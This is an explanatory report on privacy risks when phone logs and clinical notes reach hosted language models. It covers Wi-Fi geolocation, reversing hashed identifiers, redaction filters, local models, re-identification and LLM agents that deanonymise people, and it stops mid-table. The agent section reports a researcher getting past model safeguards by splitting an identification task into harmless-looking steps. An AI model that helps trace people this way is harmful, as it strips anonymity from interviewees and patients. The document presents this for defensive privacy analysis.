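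Some access points move. Among small travel routers made by GL.iNet, 4.6% moved more than a kilometre during the study. Current phones also choose a random BSSID each time they act as a hotspot, so a log entry for a friend's hotspot can't be used to look up a location.

Google's service is harder to abuse. It charges from $5 per 1,000 requests, requires at least two BSSIDs, and returns only the estimated position of the device that supposedly detected them. These limits would make a world map very expensive, but a log that lists nearby networks contains the two BSSIDs needed to locate one person.

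The owner of an access point can remove it from these maps by adding "_nomap" to the end of the network's name. Google and WiGLE already honoured the suffix, and Apple began to after Rye and Levin reported their findings. Someone in u07's household could rename the network "Marchetti Family_nomap", which would keep its position off the maps but leave the surname in the log. Only Larkmoor could do the same for the clinic's network.

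Rye and Levin also recommended that Apple stop sending the positions of neighbouring access points. In traffic that Leith captured in 2026, one of Apple's replies to an iPhone still contained 400 of them. His capture doesn't show whether outsiders can still query the map as freely as they could in 2023.

### An iPhone with location switched off

With location off, the iPhone in Leith's October 2026 measurements kept sending Apple the BSSID (hardware address) of its Wi-Fi access point. A service that looks up the quality of Wi-Fi networks sent it 97 times in 27 hours, about once every 17 minutes. The messages contained no coordinates, but if Apple has that access point on its map, it can use the address to locate the phone to within tens of metres.

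If u07 switched location off before joining the clinic's guest network, an iPhone that behaved like Leith's could still send Apple the clinic's BSSID several times in a four-hour visit. Leith tested an old phone because the decryption method doesn't work on later versions of Apple's software. The message formats in iOS 27 still include every field the old phone used, which makes it more likely that newer phones send the same data but doesn't prove it.

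An access point's address can also link messages that share no other identifier. Apple's documentation describes a rotating identifier for one kind of Wi-Fi report, meant to stop Apple from linking several reports. Leith found no identifier in those reports, but six access points appeared both in them and in another type of message sent up to 12 hours apart. Leith could not see whether Apple uses these matches to link the messages.

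### What a reader learns from a name

A reader needs a map to interpret a BSSID, but can often interpret an SSID without one. "Larkmoor Dialysis Guest" names the treatment and suggests that u07 doesn't work at the clinic, since staff would probably use another network. A language model could infer all of this without a search.

WiGLE users can also search by network name. Many families called Marchetti could have chosen "Marchetti Family", but probably only one place uses "Larkmoor Dialysis Guest". u07's phone joined the two networks 45 minutes apart, so a reader could use the clinic's location to rule out every Marchetti network more than a 45-minute journey away.

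Removing only the network the phone joined isn't enough if the log also lists networks it detected nearby, as AWARE Narrator's does. In a block of flats, the names of four neighbours' networks locate u07's home about as well as the name of u07's own, and may contain the neighbours' surnames.

Phones have also broadcast such names themselves. In *UJI Probes*, Bravenec, Torres-Sospedra and colleagues (2023) recorded the messages that devices send when they look for Wi-Fi. In one month, in a Spanish university office that usually held 14 to 20 people, they captured 1.4 million messages, 19% of which named a particular network. The messages contained 2,030 different names. Each name probably belongs to a network that some device had joined before, so together they give a partial list of where the people in and around that office had been.

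### Guessing a hash

Some organisations replace a BSSID with its hash before they share it. Anyone can reverse a plain hash by hashing every possible address until one matches, because a 48-bit address has only 2⁴⁸ possible values, or about 281 trillion. The table assumes ten billion guesses a second. One high-end gaming graphics card can run SHA-256, a common hash function, at more than twice that speed.

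| What the attacker tries | Number of addresses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible address | 281 trillion | 7.8 hours |
| All 34,322 manufacturers' blocks | 576 billion | 58 seconds |
| The addresses that Rye and Levin mapped | 2 billion | 0.2 seconds |
| One manufacturer's block | 16.8 million | 0.002 seconds |

The third row is the worst for u07, because the attacker gets a position along with each match. The attacker also needs to compute the guesses only once, however many hashes the data contain. Ali and Dyo (2020), in *Practical Hash-Based Anonymity for MAC Addresses*, cite a 2018 experiment that recovered all one million hashed addresses in 13 minutes and 22 seconds, at less than a tenth of the speed assumed here.

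Bravenec and colleagues made guessing even easier by hashing only the second half of each device's address, which leaves 16.8 million possibilities per address. They kept the first half so that other researchers could still see the manufacturer, and concluded that nobody could connect the data to real people. The one address they print has its normal length, so they presumably shortened the hash to fit. If so, some addresses share a hash, and an attacker would end up with two candidates on average. A coworker who knew the address of someone's laptop could find it in the data and see when that person was at work.

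The same arithmetic applies to phone numbers. In EmoPhone, Zhang and colleagues used MD5, an older function, to hash the numbers that participants called and texted. They write that the "original digits cannot be recovered", but mention no secret key. South Korean mobile numbers are 010 followed by eight digits, so there are 100 million possible numbers, and trying them all would take a hundredth of a second.

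An attacker can't try every possible network name, because names can be up to 32 characters long. But the attacker could hash every name in a public map, or a list of surnames followed by "Family", and either method would probably reveal u07's network name.

The recipient of a hash may already have a list that includes the original identifier. *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives an example. The FTC, which acts against companies that mislead consumers, alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook hashed email addresses of its users and visitors, knowing that Facebook would reverse the hashing. Facebook could do this by hashing its own users' email addresses and comparing the results. The FTC also brought a case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers by the hashed hardware addresses of their phones.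 It did not need to show that anyone had reversed those hashes, because each one still identified the same phone on every visit.

Slower hash functions help somewhat. If each guess took a tenth of a second, trying two billion mapped addresses would take one processor more than six years. But an attacker who knew that u07 lived in Portland could try a million local access points in 28 hours, and could try the 200 nearest the clinic in 20 seconds.

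Ali and Dyo therefore combine a slow function with a secret, and they keep only part of each hash so that different addresses can share a result. They designed this for counting traffic, where a few mix-ups do no harm. With a 24-bit result, a data set can hold about 168,000 addresses before 1% of them clash. So few clashes suit traffic counts but do little to hide one household. Among a million access points in Portland, the chance that any other shared u07's result would be only about 6%.

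### Secret keys and random codes

Adding a long random key to each address before hashing prevents this guessing. *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020) calculates that a million graphics cards would need about 1.9 quadrillion years to try every 128-bit key, even if the attacker already knew the address behind one of the hashes. But if a lab uses one key for a whole study and the key leaks, every hash in the study becomes as easy to reverse as one made without a key.

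The alternative is to give each network a random code and keep a table matching codes to networks. EmoPhone replaced Wi-Fi and Bluetooth addresses with codes from a standard Python library. The library can generate codes at random or compute them from the input with MD5 or another old hash function, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which they did. Anyone with the data can check, because the thirteenth digit is 4 in a random code and 3 or 5 in a computed one. Computed codes would be plain hashes in a different format, and an attacker could probably reverse them.

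Random codes and keyed hashes reveal the same information to a model provider, including when a phone returns to a network and which participants use the same network. Safe Harbor, however, is stricter about codes derived from a patient's data. The table below is an invented example with three participants.

| Participant | Most nights | Tuesday, 07:25 to 11:35 | Thursday, 07:25 to 11:35 |
|---|---|---|---|
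| u07 | N1 | N2 | N2 |
| u12 | N1 | N3 | N3 |
| u31 | N4 | N2 | N2 |

u07 and u12 almost certainly live together, so anyone who identifies u12 has also found u07's home. u07 and u31 spend the same four hours in the same place twice a week, which suggests dialysis. If u31 got hold of the data and recognised their own mornings, they would know that N2 was the clinic and could list every other participant who went there.

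In EmoPhone, the codes could also partly undo the protection from shifting each person's longitude by a different amount. Suppose two participants' phones detect the same access point in the same minute, and their published longitudes are 31.42 and -12.88. The phones must have been close together, so nearly all of the 44.30-degree gap is the difference between their offsets. An attacker could repeat this for other pairs to put most of the participants on one map, then use a single known place, such as the campus, to find the real longitudes. This is an inference, and it works only if a network has the same code in every participant's file. Zhang and colleagues say the codes let researchers study who was near whom, which suggests that it does.

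A lab that sends data to a hosted model doesn't need permanent codes, because its software can draw new ones for each question, just as it can for participants. The prompt still shows that u07 went back to N2 on Thursday, but the provider can't use the code to connect this week's prompt with last week's. Someone could still connect them by the times if both include a visit from 07:25 to 11:35.

### Labels, and the options compared

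A label such as "home network" shows the model what kind of place the phone is in, which a code does not. The lab's software could assign the label to whichever network the phone uses on most nights, much as AWARE Narrator uses night-time GPS positions to find a person's home. This rule would sometimes be wrong, such as for someone who works nights at a hospital. Because every participant's home network gets the same label, a reader can no longer see that u07 and u12 live together.

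The table shows what each option would do to lines 1 and 2 of u07's log.

| Replacement | What the provider receives | What a reader could still learn | What the model can't work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing from either line | Nothing from Wi-Fi | Whether u07 was at home or out |
| Plain hash | Two long strings | Probably both networks, after some guessing | What kind of place each one is |
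| Hash with a secret key | Two long strings | Repeat visits and shared networks, or everything if the key leaks | What kind of place each one is |
| Permanent random code | N1, N2 | Repeat visits and shared networks, or everything if the table leaks | What kind of place each one is |
| New random code for each prompt | N1, N2 | Repeat visits within one prompt | What kind of place each one is |
| Label | "Home network", "clinic network" | That u07 went from home to a clinic | Which clinic, or whether two visits were to the same one |

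For the nurse's question, the best choice is probably a label for home and a new random code for everything else. The data could then show when u07 was at home and whether u07 had gone back to the same place, without giving the model the word "dialysis" or anything that could be located on a map.

### The address attached to every request

If an app on u07's phone calls the model directly, the provider receives u07's IP address, even if the Wi-Fi details and all other identifiers have been removed from the prompt. The server needs that address to return its answer.

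How much the address reveals depends on where the phone is:

- On home Wi-Fi, it belongs to the household's broadband connection and may stay the same for weeks or months. Public databases usually give the city or area, and the internet company knows the customer's name.
- On the clinic's guest network, it may be registered to Larkmoor, in which case it reveals the visit.
- On mobile data, the phone company often shares one address among many customers, so it reveals much less.

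Two prompts sent from u07's home would probably have the same IP address, so the provider could link them even if they had different participant codes. If someone in the household also used its chatbot at home, the provider's records could include the same IP address alongside that person's name and email address. A provider would have little reason to look for such a match, but an intruder or investigator might.

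GLOSS doesn't have this problem, because the lab's computer makes the calls and OpenAI sees the lab's IP address. An app maker can get the same result with a relay server that forwards each phone's prompt to the model and passes the answer back. The provider then sees the relay's address for every user.

The relay must be set up not to forward the sender's IP address, which relay software often adds to the request in a separate field. It should also remove the phone's model, language and software version, which the app may send. Web servers commonly log every visitor's IP address, so the relay becomes another place where someone can find those addresses unless the app maker turns this logging off or deletes the logs quickly. A relay also hides people only among its other users, so in a study of 12, the provider knows that each prompt came from one of 12 people.

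The app maker, or whoever runs the relay, can see both the IP address and the prompt. That may be acceptable if u07's clinic runs it, since the clinic already has the data and can conveniently replace network names at the relay. If another company runs it, one more organisation can read u07's health data.

A virtual private network (VPN) forwards the phone's encrypted traffic without being able to read it. The VPN company sees u07's IP address and which provider u07 is contacting, while the provider sees the prompt and the VPN's address. Since the clinic's server never handles the prompt, the app on the phone has to remove any names and places before sending the prompt.

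## Automatic filters and models that run locally

A nurse could remove the identifiers from one day's log by hand, but a clinic that sends prompts all day needs software for this. A redaction filter runs on the clinic's own computer and removes identifiers from each prompt before it goes to the model's provider. The clinic can also run the model itself, on a hospital server or the patient's phone, so that no prompt goes to another company.

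### What a filter does to one prompt

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, describe a filter that other programs can use simply by sending their requests through it. It works in five steps:

1. It looks for identifiers. Patterns find those with a fixed shape, such as email addresses. A tagger, which is a small model trained to mark names, places and organisations, finds those without one. A language model on the same computer can look for sensitive passages that both have missed.
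2. It replaces each identifier with a numbered placeholder such as [PERSON_1]. A value that appears twice gets the same placeholder both times, so the hosted model can tell that two lines concern the same person.
3. It stores the placeholders and the originals in a lookup table.
4. It sends the altered prompt.
5. It searches the answer for placeholders and puts the originals back.

In u07's log, line 2 would become "joined [NETWORK_2]" and line 5 would include "Sitting on [PLACE_1]". If the model answered that u07 left [NETWORK_2] and rested on [PLACE_1], the nurse would see the clinic's network name and Alder Street in their place. The nurse could not have gotten either name from the Safe Harbor version of the log.

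Clock times are harder to replace, because a model can't work out how long passed between [TIME_1] and [TIME_2]. A filter could shift them instead. When preparing real Stanford notes for release, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026, *SHIELD*) shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, which kept the gaps between visits. As with EmoPhone's fixed shift in longitude, this protection fails for the whole record once someone learns one true date.

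The model can also misinterpret placeholders. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested filters that gave "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" different numbers, so a model might treat one person as two. The model may also reword a placeholder or invent a new one. The filter in *PromptGraph* (2026) replaces a placeholder with the original text only if the placeholder matches an entry in the table and passes further checks. Otherwise it leaves the placeholder in the answer, so the nurse might read "[PLACE_3]" but would not get the wrong street.

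The lookup table is as sensitive as a list linking participant codes to names. Agyemang and colleagues keep it only in the computer's memory and discard it after each answer. If the program crashes, nobody can restore that answer, but they consider a copy on disk the greater risk.

A filter that fails without warning would send the whole log, so the tool described in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) returns nothing if any of its detectors fails.

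### How much filters find, and what they remove by mistake

A filter's recall is the share of identifiers it finds, and its precision is the share of removed items that are identifiers.

Yashwant and colleagues ran their filters on 100 invented résumés containing 900 identifiers. A filter that used patterns and the applicant's own name found 800. It missed the referee's name on every résumé because it couldn't recognise names other than the applicant's. Adding a tagger brought the total to 900 and took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, compared with about nine seconds for a typical call to a language model. Every résumé had the same layout and only five different referee names appeared, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the filter would work on real text.

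Clinical notes are harder to filter. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), patterns alone found 57% of the identifiers in notes about children with cancer. Researchers have reported much better results with language models, but Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) surveyed that work in *Not What the Doctor Ordered* and found that the studies used different data and measures. Some reported only accuracy, the share of all words handled correctly, which is misleading because most words are not identifiers. In the survey team's own tests, one version of Microsoft's free filter Presidio had 98% accuracy on hospital discharge summaries but missed a quarter of the identifying words.

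The table gives results from that survey and two other benchmarks. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) used records from a UK hospital group.

| Source | Text | Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghakasiri and colleagues | 204 referral letters | Presidio | 76% | 17% |
| Aghakasiri and colleagues | 204 referral letters | Llama 3.3, run locally | 99% | 75% |
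| Aghakasiri and colleagues | 2,000 discharge summaries | Llama 3.3, run locally | 94% | 73% |
| Kuo and colleagues | 3,650 UK records | Microsoft's Azure service | 95% | 93% |
| Burkin | 1,307 nursing notes | Patterns, tagger and a local Gemma 4 model | 99% | 54% |
| Burkin | 1,307 nursing notes | Patterns and the same Gemma model | 97% | 83% |
| Burkin | 1,307 nursing notes | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 33% | 59% |

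The scores are only roughly comparable because Burkin counted an identifier as found if the filter removed any part of it, while the other two teams scored individual words. The Azure service runs in Microsoft's cloud, so a clinic using it would send Microsoft the original notes.

Perfect recall is probably unrealistic even for people. Kuo and colleagues had two clinicians mark the same records, and one found 98.6% of the words that the other had marked. In every disagreement, one of them had overlooked something.

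The last row of the table shows why a clinic should test a filter on its own notes. OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter as a free model small enough to run on a laptop, and its model card reports 98% recall on a large synthetic test set. A hospital with notes like Burkin's that relied on this figure would have sent two-thirds of the identifiers to the provider. OpenAI trained the filter on eight categories centred on private individuals, and recommends further training where local rules differ and human review in medical settings. In OpenAI's test on synthetic medical and legal questions, training the filter on a tenth of the available examples raised a score combining precision and recall from 54% to 96%.

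A filter with low precision can remove clinically important words. Aghakasiri and colleagues took 500 words that Llama 3.3 had wrongly removed from each set of notes, and a computer scientist and a physician checked whether each loss changed the medical content. It did for 89 of the words from the letters and 252 of those from the discharge summaries. Physicians rated about three-quarters of these changes as serious. If the samples are typical, Llama removed about two clinically relevant words from each letter and thirteen from each summary. Replacing the placeholders with the original words corrects the text the nurse reads, but the hosted model has already answered without those words.

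Asking a model to check its own work can make detection worse. When Burkin had Gemma review the identifiers it had just found, the model discarded about a quarter of the real ones. Review helped only when it covered another detector's findings and excluded place names.

### Coordinates and Wi-Fi names in the tests

These results provide almost no evidence about phone logs. Posada and colleagues labelled nine categories in their notes, none for coordinates or network names. The UK records contained no IP addresses or device identifiers. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tests filters on badly formatted text, includes IP addresses but no coordinates or network names. The filter in *SurrogateShield* (2026) detects 22 types of identifier, but not coordinates or network names.

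The synthetic set that OpenAI used does label coordinates, but OpenAI counted them as addresses and published no separate score for them, so the 98% does not show how many coordinates the filter found. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) comes closer to phone data. It covers personal data in apps' network traffic, and its labels include precise location and hardware addresses.

A lab can avoid much of the guesswork because its database lists every network name the phone recorded. The filter can search each outgoing prompt for those names, just as Yashwant and colleagues' filters search for the applicant's name. Pattern matching can find coordinates because they have a recognisable format. Presidio lets users add their own detectors, according to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*.

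Typed notes are still hard to filter. If u07 wrote "back at the Marchettis'", a search for "Marchetti Family" would miss it. Searching for each word separately would catch the surname but would also replace "family" wherever u07 used it.

Alder Street is the item these tools are most likely to miss. Posada and colleagues tested four large models, and the best found 66% of the locations in their notes. The best model they trained to run locally found 55%. In a stress test, OpenAI's filter found 41% of private addresses when the sentence first made clear that an address was coming, and 21% when the address stood alone.

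### What 99% recall means for a whole file

If a filter finds a share r of identifiers (its recall) and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it finds all n identifiers in a file is rⁿ. With 99% recall and 200 identifiers, that is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

A file with 200 identifiers is long but realistic. In the 2025 survey, referral letters averaged 35 identifying words, with a maximum of 201, and discharge summaries averaged 70.

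| Recall | 35 identifiers | 70 identifiers | 200 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 70% | 49% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 93% | 82% |

For a 95% chance that a file with 200 identifiers is clean, the filter would need a recall of about 99.97%.

Misses are not independent, because the same identifier often recurs. A month of u07's log might contain "Marchetti Family" thirty times. Burkin's tool looks for every occurrence of each identifier its language model finds, so finding the name once is enough. If the 200 identifiers were only 20 different values, repeated, the chance of a clean file at 99% recall would be about 82%. But if the filter missed the surname, it would probably miss it on all thirty nights.

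Burkin's results show how much the number of identifiers in a document matters. The nursing notes had fewer than one each on average, and the most thorough version of the software missed 10 in total, so at least 1,297 of the 1,307 notes had none left. The same software missed 1,371 identifiers in 494 discharge summaries, nearly three per summary. Those summaries were partly artificial, because Burkin had filled the blanks in de-identified text with invented names, so results on real ones might differ.

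An identifier that a filter misses doesn't always expose a patient. In the UK records, all but 31 of the 6,901 names belonged to health workers, whose names Safe Harbor lets a clinic keep. Even if a filter catches every identifier, the events described in a file can still identify someone.

### A model that reads sensor data on the phone

In *PocketTSLM*, Rosenblattl, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) used an iPhone Air to run a language model that reads heart and brain recordings. The app makes no network connections while the model is running.

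The main obstacle was the length of the data. Language models process text in tokens, and the standard text format used for comparison needs three tokens per reading. A ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG) with 12 leads and 1,000 readings per lead would take 36,000 tokens, but the model accepts at most 8,192. PocketTSLM adds a small network that turns every four readings into one vector, a list of numbers that the language model takes in place of a token. This cuts the ECG to 3,000 vectors.

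The phone version of the model identified the sleep stage correctly in 17 of 20 (85%) brain recordings, each 30 seconds long. The margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way because there were so few recordings, but the original model scored a similar 81% on a much larger set. The phone version also gave the same answer as the original on all 20 recordings, including the three mistakes, which suggests that moving the model to the phone did not change its accuracy.

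The model took 3.0 seconds to begin answering a question about a brain recording and 11.6 seconds for one about an ECG. It used up to 4.2 GiB of memory, a large part of a phone's memory. The team did not measure battery use or accuracy on ECGs, and tested the model only on existing research recordings.

PocketTSLM interprets one short recording at a time, so it could not answer the nurse's question about u07's Tuesday, which depends on places, times and a typed note. Its language model has one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the team warns that a larger one might not fit in a phone's memory.

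### Teenagers' messages on a secure server

A research server can run much larger models. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied Instagram messages donated by 80 American adolescents, all with a history of depression or of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. People who had not joined the study wrote more than two-thirds of the about 2.4 million messages.

Software first removed or replaced names, locations, account details and web addresses. It labelled each participant "SELF" and gave every other person in an archive a number that stayed the same throughout. Ten models with published weights and 8 to 120 billion parameters then predicted the participants' questionnaire answers. All ten ran inside the secure system, and the team sent no messages to a hosted model.

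Ding and colleagues call de-identification "a risk-reduction measure" and do not claim it makes the messages anonymous. The researchers never read the messages, which protected the teenagers and their friends but also meant nobody could check by eye what the software had missed. Running the models locally limited the harm from any missed name, because the name stayed on a server that already held the archive.

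The predictions were only modestly accurate. The best methods matched 75% of participants' exact answers about bad experiences with peers online, but no method matched more than 22% on feelings of belonging. On five of the eight questionnaires, the predicted scores had almost no relationship to how participants ranked. Ding and colleagues attributed much of this to the messages, since a kind message does not show that the recipient felt supported. They did not test a hosted model, so the results do not show whether one would have done better.

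### What local models give up

Small models are worse than large ones at finding identifiers. Posada and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted model, label about 13,000 notes, then used the labels to train a model with 184 million parameters that can run on an ordinary workstation. Averaged across the nine categories, recall was 90% for Gemini and 81% for the small model. Among the older models that Kuo and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 7B invented medical history. Llama 3 8B found 99% of identifiers, but fewer than one in ten of the words it removed were identifiers.

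Newer models have narrowed the gap, but they need better hardware. The Gemma 4 model in Burkin's filter has 26 billion parameters and took 0.4 seconds per nursing note on a workstation with a 16 GB graphics card. A hospital can buy such a workstation, but the model is far too large for u07's phone.

A clinic could use a local model for easy questions and a hosted one for the rest. Agyemang and colleagues had a model with three billion parameters sort requests this way, and it kept 94% of the requests containing personal details on the user's computer. Together with a filter and a step that reworded the remaining prompts, this sorting left no identifier fully intact in any of 500 invented documents. They did not measure the quality of the local answers, so a clinic can't tell from this how much quality it would lose.

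### What can still go wrong on the device

When the model runs locally, the provider gets no copy of the prompt, but the log on u07's phone and anything the phone's maker has collected remain. The app can also upload the model's answers, include them in a backup or write them to a log file. Rosenblattl and colleagues note that HIPAA or the GDPR may still apply, depending on who runs the app and what happens to the data afterwards.

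Keeping everything on the phone also makes errors harder to notice. If an update made PocketTSLM misread ECGs, its developers would have no central logs showing the mistakes. They would need patients or clinicians to report the mistakes, or a way to collect error reports that contain no health data.

Replacing GPT-4o with a local model in GLOSS would end the transfers to OpenAI but would not protect the lab's database from an intruder. The main remaining risk for the lab would be its own server, where GLOSS already runs its code.

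### Renting hardware that isolates the model

A clinic without a suitable computer can rent a trusted execution environment, a part of a cloud machine that the hardware isolates from everything else running on it. Agyemang and colleagues explain that the clinic's software first checks a document, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code and settings in the environment. The software sends the prompt only if these match what the clinic expects.

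The model receives the full prompt, so the protection doesn't make its answers worse. Other customers on the same machine and the cloud company's ordinary staff can't read the prompt. A compromised hardware manufacturer might still be able to, and an attacker might infer the contents from side effects such as timing. The signed document shows only which code is running, so the clinic needs another way to know that the code doesn't save the prompt.

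## Identifying people from what is left after scrubbing

Even if a hospital's filter removes every name, date and address from a patient's notes, it leaves the diagnosis, the treatment and remarks about the patient's life, because the notes would be useless without them. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used real notes from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York City, to measure how often someone could identify the right patient from such details.

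### Guessing whom a scrubbed note describes

They took 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients and scrubbed them with Philter, a free tool from the University of California, San Francisco. Then they simulated an attack:

1. They trained BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on notes from 80% of the patients. Six copies each learned to predict one fact: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance (public or private), whether the patient's ZIP code area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note.
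2. The copies made their predictions for about 17,000 patients whose notes they had not seen.
3. The researchers searched a patient database for everyone who matched. They could also accept several guesses for one fact, such as "Brooklyn or Queens", which made the group likelier to include the right patient but also larger.
4. They calculated the chance of picking the right patient at random from that group.

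All six predictions beat random guessing, even when BERT was trained on only 1,000 notes. It predicted the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, as expected, since Safe Harbor doesn't require hospitals to remove words like "she" or "pregnant". At the best setting, the whole attack had a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, or about 1 in 300. That is about 37 times the chance from always guessing the most common value for each fact, which was 0.0091% at best.

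### Working back from a diagnosis

Jiang and colleagues explain the result with a causal diagram. Who a person is affects their protected details (such as date of birth and ZIP code), their medical facts, and apparently harmless facts such as hobbies, all of which go into the note. Scrubbing removes the protected details, but a reader can still infer the kind of person from the medical facts or the hobbies, and then infer the missing details from that.

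The paper's example is a note about a patient who "is pregnant and loves dressage". A reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area. Similarly, "dialysis" in u07's log suggests that u07 has public insurance, because most Americans on long-term dialysis qualify for Medicare whatever their age.

To test this, the researchers had the model predict a patient's borough from different amounts of text. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is roughly the chance that the model gives a higher score for, say, the Bronx to a patient who lives there than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 50 and perfect predictions score 100.

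| What the model read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 50.0 |
| The diagnosis alone | 58.6 |
| The scrubbed note | 78.4 |
| The full note | 82.8 |

Scrubbing therefore lowered the attacker's score by only 4.4 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the attacker's remaining success to the apparently harmless facts, but the scrubbed notes also contained medical details beyond the diagnosis, plus any identifiers that Philter missed. The hospital system also has three sites. If staff at each site write in a recognisable way, BERT could have learned to tell the sites apart, which would give clues to where patients live, since they often live near their hospital. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

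The paradox in the title is that complete privacy would require removing the medical content too. That follows from the diagram, but the diagram shows only that some information leaks. The leak from a diagnosis alone was small. Guessing someone's borough slightly better than chance does not identify them.

### How much weight 0.34% can bear

The experiment greatly favored the attacker by supplying training notes from the same hospital, with the true answers attached, and a database containing every patient. Jiang and colleagues point out that voter lists are public, but those lists don't record a person's insurance or the month a hospital wrote a note about them. An attacker would need something like an insurer's claims file. Someone with that file would already know who had been treated, but would learn what the notes said.

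The 0.34% is also the highest figure from any combination of settings the researchers tried. They multiplied the six success rates together, which is exact only if mistakes about different facts are unrelated.

Other choices made the attack weaker than a real one might be. The six facts can combine in 5,760 ways, so if the database held all 170,283 patients, about 30 people would share each combination on average. Predicting all six facts correctly would then have found the right person only about 3% of the time. Clinical notes usually give the patient's age, and Safe Harbor lets hospitals keep ages up to 89, but age was not one of the six facts. An attacker whose list included ages could often cut a group of 30 to one or two people. A real attacker could also search for the patient's hobbies or job instead of choosing at random.

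Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% to the 278 million Americans in urban areas and conclude that accepting this risk would expose more than 800,000 people. Identifying that many people would require a training set and a patient list for each hospital system of similar size. With one national list, far more people would match each set of predictions, so the chance of picking the right one would fall.

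HIPAA sets no numerical threshold to compare with the NYU result of 0.34%, but Ontario's privacy commissioner has used 9%, or 1 in 11, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026). The NYU result is about 26 times lower. However, it is an average, and a patient with a rare disease or an unusual life could be much easier to identify.

### The dispute over de-identification

Defenders of de-identification point out that properly de-identified data has rarely been re-identified. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) collected the known cases in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. Summarising the evidence in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) report that researchers had published six attacks on health data, none on clinical text, and that most had succeeded on data not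 prepared to a recognised standard. The one attack on properly prepared data had a success rate of 0.013%, or about 1 record in 7,700.

That is about 26 times lower than the NYU figure, but one attack is very little evidence. The reviewers also had a financial interest in the subject. In a 2015 correction, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues disclosed that all four did paid consulting on de-identification and that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company in the field.

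Ford and colleagues also cite a US study that found no case of a patient being re-identified or harmed after breaches between 2019 and 2021 exposed more than 90 million health records. This is weak support, because most of those records came from hospitals' internal servers or emails and probably still had names on them, so thieves would not have needed to re-identify anyone. Victims of a later fraud also may not know that it resulted from a breach.

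Another defence, from the epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2015), is that critics wrongly treat a record that is unique in a sample as if it were unique in the whole population, and treat a unique record as if it were already linked to a name. If u07 is the only 58-year-old dialysis patient in a study, there may still be dozens in Portland.

*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019) describes a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct when the attacker has data on only part of the population. Among matches the model rated more than 95% likely to be correct, less than 6.7% were wrong on average. An attacker can use such a model to ignore doubtful matches. However, the model works on tables with a fixed set of columns, so a clinical note would have to be turned into one first.

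Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, wrote that there is "no evidence that de-identification works either in theory or in practice". They argued that defenders' reassuring risk figures assume attackers with artificially limited knowledge. A list of published attacks has a related weakness as a measure of risk, because it depends on how often researchers attempt attacks and report the results.

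Ford and colleagues estimate that the risk of identifying a patient is close to zero. They multiply the probabilities that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it, and that the attacker can access the data. But this calculation omits a risk they describe elsewhere in the paper, that a person's circumstances can identify them even when the software misses no identifiers. One of their examples is a patient on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift.

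Their conclusion also depends on keeping the text in a secure environment, where only approved researchers can read it and nobody can bring in other data to match against it. That is sensible for research, and the risk there may well be as low as they think. But a clinic that sends a prompt to a hosted model takes the text out of that kind of environment.

### Agents that look people up

Until recently, tracing someone from a few remarks took a skilled person hours, so few people were worth the effort. Language-model agents can now do it with little human work by planning searches, running them and comparing the results.

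In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its software had conducted with professionals about how they use AI, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 125 interviews with scientists and used a model to pick out the 24 that mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for that work and found it for six. In some cases it was a thesis, which has only one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

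Li avoided the models' safeguards by splitting the task of identifying people into steps that looked harmless. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the people in 33 of the same interviews. They named nine people, apparently correctly, and two others who did not fit. They also tested 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. After software removed the links and other direct identifiers, an LLM agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. The researchers warn that these users were probably never trying to hide, which makes their profiles easier to identify than most.

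Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested an agent on search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and the agent named 10 people whose public records matched the searches. The agent also named one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations. The researchers could confirm that this name was right because the conversations came from their own group of at most 12 users.

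Such counts depend on which cases the researchers could check. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 invented interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, so that the correct identities were known. After reviewers removed direct identifiers, the five best agents each named 47% to 48% of the people.

| Source | Anonymous text | Correctly named |
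|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews with scientists | 6 (the published work, not always a single author) |
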